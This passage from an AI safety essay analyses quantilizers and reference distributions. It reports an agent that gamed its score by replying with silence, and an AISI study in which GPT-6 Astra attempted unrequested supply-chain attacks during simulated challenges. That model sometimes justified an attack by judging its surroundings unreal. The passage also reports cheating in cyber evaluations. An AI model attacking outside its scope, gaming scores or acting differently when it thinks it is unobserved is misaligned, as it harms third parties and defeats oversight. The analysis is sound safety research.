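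With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then did the same, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5 out of 1. Starting the silence used much of the limit, but once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing used very little. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the transcript. With a limit of 10 nats, it moved towards silence with moderate success.

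GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. Giving the agent a longer conversation with the same total budget didn't make silence less frequent, and in the 20-nat case made it more frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

With ten nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does only about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent therefore probably moved further from human text than from the base model's approximation of it.

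The experiment is good evidence that an agent can redirect an imitator into simple, unhelpful behaviour while diverging little from it. It doesn't show that the best-scoring policies are generally simple, which the theorem also requires. Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify this. The divergence budgets were also loose for a quantilizer. A 1% cutoff on whole transcripts has a divergence of 4.6 nats, while 20 nats corresponds to a cutoff of about one in 485 million.

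#### Using the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models of the staff give "cancel everything" probabilities of 0.1%, 0.01% and zero, the imitator uses zero. These lowest values usually add up to less than 100%, and the imitator asks a person for help the rest of the time.

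If the set of hypotheses includes the correct one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real staff do, so a limit relative to the imitator is also a limit relative to the staff. This holds for a limit on KL divergence and, by the same reasoning, for a quantilizer's 1/q limit.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse that approach where a catastrophe is possible. The agent also needs someone to ask, although a theorem from earlier work implies that it will ask less often over time.

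### When ordinary behaviour is already harmful

When developers adopt a stronger base model, its ordinary behaviour becomes the new standard. That behaviour may be worse in ways that matter, and if it is, even a perfect copy of the reference distribution is little help.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI in September 2026, reports a worrying example. The researchers gave OpenAI models simulated security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available. They counted how often a model tried, without being asked, to insert harmful code into software outside the challenge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for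 GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios.

Suppose a developer used either of the two newer models as the reference distribution for these challenges. The 1/q bound then limits the chance of an attack as follows:

| Cutoff q | Limit with GPT-5.6 Sol | Limit with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (copy the model) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 58.4% |
| 30% | 21% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 63% | none |
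| 5% | none | none |

When q is 10%, the formula gives a limit of 292% for GPT-6 Astra, which rules out nothing because it is above 100%. Quantilizing can't bring the guaranteed limit below the value in the first row, whatever q the developer chooses.

These limits describe the worst case. If attacking runs score no better than the rest, the chance of an attack stays at 29.2% whatever the cutoff, and if attacks waste time and score badly, selection reduces it. But in AISI's tests, the model pursued the attacks as a way to solve the challenge, so a score that counts solved challenges could easily favour them. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A fixed threshold has the same difficulty. If every run reaches it, the chance of an attack remains 29.2%.

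The rates come from unusual conditions. Other AI models simulated the results of every action, so the tested models could not reach any real system. The researchers turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity. They gave an AI model guidance on what was likely to elicit the behaviour, had it write 100 scenarios, and ran each one five times. Some runs ended before an attack was complete, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

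The main doubt is whether GPT-6 Astra behaved differently because it recognized the simulation. It often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified an attack by saying they weren't. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase over earlier models. They still find the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. The figures show that a newer reference can be worse in some situations, but they don't estimate how often the model would attack in normal use.

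In the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. No choice of q could guarantee such a drop, because even copying the model exactly (q = 100%) leaves the rate at 52%. A language model's prompt helps define the reference distribution, and improving it may help more than adjusting the cutoff. But even with the added sentence, the attack rate was 8.2%, so q = 10% only guarantees a rate of at most 82%.

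Capability can also make each harmful action worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The bound on expected harm depends on how often the reference does harm and how much it does each time. Raising the rate from 6.3% to 29.2% multiplies the reference's expected harm by 4.6. If an average attack also did three times as much damage, the expected harm would rise by a factor of almost 14.

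A test that finds no attacks doesn't remove the problem unless it includes many runs. If a developer sees no attacks in 50 independent runs, the true reference rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level, so the limit on the agent's attack rate at q = 10% would be 58%. To guarantee a limit of 1% at that cutoff, the reference rate must be at most 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 runs without an attack to establish. The runs must also resemble the situations the agent will meet.

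### Selecting from plans already selected

The reference distribution can become more extreme even if every base model behaves well. This would happen, for example, if the hospital quantilized at 10%, then treated the accepted plans as the new reference and quantilized at 10% again.

After the first round, the reference contains only the top 10% of staff plans, each ten times as likely as before. If the score hasn't changed, the top 10% of this new distribution are the top 1% of the original staff plans, since 10% × 10% = 1%. Similarly, k rounds at cutoff q give the same result as one round at q^k, and each remaining plan is 1/q^k times as likely as it was in the original reference.

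| Rounds at 10% | Average score | Multiplier relative to staff | Worst-case chance of a flaw found in 1 of 10,000 staff plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 67.5 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 76.7 | 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 83.7 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 89.6 | 10,000 | 100% |

An auditor who compared each year's plans only with the previous year's would report a multiplier of 10 every time.

A fixed threshold doesn't compound in this way. If the agent keeps only plans that score at least 73.3 and makes them the new reference, they all already pass, so applying the threshold again changes nothing and the multiplier relative to the staff stays at 100. This seems to be the strongest advantage of a fixed threshold in a system that learns from its own output.

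Both calculations assume that the new reference reproduces the selected plans exactly, but a retrained model also writes new ones. Suppose that after each 10% selection, the hospital trains a model whose plans have the same average score as the selected plans and the original standard deviation of 10. The average selected score after three rounds is then about 102.7 instead of 83.7. The third round accepts only scores above 97.9, which fewer than one staff plan in a million would reach. The model may also write plans that the staff never would, and then no finite multiplier relative to the staff exists. Under a fixed threshold, this kind of retraining would also make scores drift upward, but the selection would weaken each round because more of the model's plans would pass.

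Penalized training compounds as well. With penalty strength β, one round ideally multiplies P(a) by exp(U(a)/β), apart from a constant, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also shows. Using the result as the next reference multiplies it by the same factor again, so after k rounds:

Q(a) is proportional to P(a) × exp(k × U(a)/β)

A single round with a penalty of β/k would produce the same result. If β is 10 points, scoring 10 points more than another plan multiplies a plan's relative odds by about 2.7 after one round, 20 after three and 22,000 after ten.

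### Studies that update the reference during training

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that developers who train language models on human preferences almost always keep the initial fine-tuned model as the reference. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm behind much of this work, originally compared each policy with the one just before it.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests updating the reference model during training. It does this with DPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and with two related methods, IPO and KTO. A "soft" update blends some of the current model's parameters into the reference at every training step. A "hard" update replaces the reference with the current model at fixed intervals.

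| Method | Gain in win rate, Reddit summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Gain on general benchmarks (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.4% | 9.5 points |
| IPO | 14.3% | 15.1 points |
| KTO | 15% | 2.3 points |

Gorbatovski and colleagues also report that updating the reference reduces over-optimization. In ordinary DPO, both the preferred and the rejected responses often become less likely during training, and the lost probability moves to responses in neither group. In a small artificial problem, updating the reference reversed this for DPO and IPO. Real language models trained with an updated reference scored higher than those trained with the ordinary methods on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, at the same KL divergence from the original model.

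This is compatible with the compounding argument because Gorbatovski and colleagues compare models that have moved equally far from the start. They acknowledge that updating the reference also lets a model move further, but argue that distance from the original is harmless if the results improve. Their methods also learned from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas the hospital's agent would be exploiting one flawed score round after round.

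The evidence is also poorly suited to finding rare disasters. GPT-4 models judged the quality of the responses, and the comparison of helpfulness and harmlessness at equal divergence used 150 test prompts, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses would almost certainly not appear. The study gives a good reason to update the reference when the aim is better ordinary answers, but little evidence about whether the original limit on unknown harm still holds after the update.

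### Successors and the source of trust

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and this gets harder to answer as capability grows. People can supply a distribution for tasks they already do. No human record exists for tasks beyond human ability, so the reference distribution has to come from a model, and someone must have a reason to trust that model. If a quantilizer produced the model, the same question applies to the distribution that quantilizer used.

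A design is robust to scale if it keeps working, or at least fails gracefully, as capabilities change. A threshold agent loses this property when its task becomes too hard, because its multiplier can rise even if its settings stay the same. A quantilizer loses it when its reference distribution becomes harmful, because the multiplier stays the same while the harm it multiplies grows.

A quantilizer might also not keep its rule in its successors, and this risk grows over many generations. Suppose 1% of the successor designs in the reference distribution are maximizers, and these have the highest scores. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one of them 10% of the time. If every generation faces the same choice, the chance that at least one of ten picks a maximizer is 65%, compared with about 10% if each generation sampled from the reference distribution. Once a maximizer is picked, the original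 bound no longer applies to anything it does.

Fixed thresholds have a small advantage here. Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing results on agents that can trust their successors cover only limited decision procedures, such as satisficing, where the agent aims for a threshold. Such an agent can accept a successor because it has reason to believe the successor will reach the threshold, without predicting each of its actions. But a maximizer might reach the threshold too, as Armstrong's argument implies, so the results show that a threshold agent can pass on its rule but not that it will.

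### Freezing or updating the reference

Freezing the reference distribution preserves the meaning of the 1/q bound. If the hospital audited its staff's plans in 2026 and still draws from them in 2030, the audit still applies. But the old plans gradually become less useful. New suppliers have zero probability under them, so a quantilizer that draws only from these plans will never use a new supplier, even one that charges half as much as everyone else.

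A frozen ranking also doesn't protect the hospital if the agent draws its plans from a source other than the old staff, such as a new model. Suppose the agent accepts any plan that would have been in the old staff's top 1%. That top 1% always begins at 73.3, so the rule is a fixed threshold. It doesn't limit how far the agent's plans can depart from the staff's, because the new model may write plans that the staff never did.

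The reference can change safely only if someone controls what enters it. New plans that staff write without the agent's help can bring in new suppliers without adding any selection. But it is hard to keep the agent's choices out of the record once people start copying them. If half of next year's staff plans are copies of the agent's top-1% choices and the other half are written as before, the top 1% of the combined record begins at a score of about 85.4, which only one in 5,000 of the original staff plans reached. The hospital would have raised its multiplier from 100 to about 5,000 without changing q or deciding to retrain anything.

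When the hospital wants to train on selected plans, it can set one limit for the whole series of updates. A total multiplier of 1,000 allows three rounds of training on the top 10% of plans, or nine rounds on the top 50%. This accounting works only if the model reproduces the selected plans closely, so the hospital should also keep the original reference and check how often new plans fall outside it. A fresh audit can justify a new starting point, but a higher average score can't, because this training would raise the score even if the score were flawed.

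The reason for updating a threshold also matters. If the hospital opens another ward, raising t makes sense because more patients need supplies. But if it raises t after every model upgrade so that 1% of plans always pass, it has replaced a fixed standard based on the wards' needs with a rank cutoff.

Keeping t fixed is riskier when the task gets harder. The hospital can limit this risk by allowing the agent only 100 attempts, which caps its multiplier at 100. With the mean at 40, the agent would find a plan that scores at least 73.3 only about 4% of the time. Otherwise, it would hand the decision to a buyer, who could lower the minimum for that quarter after checking which wards can manage with fewer syringes.
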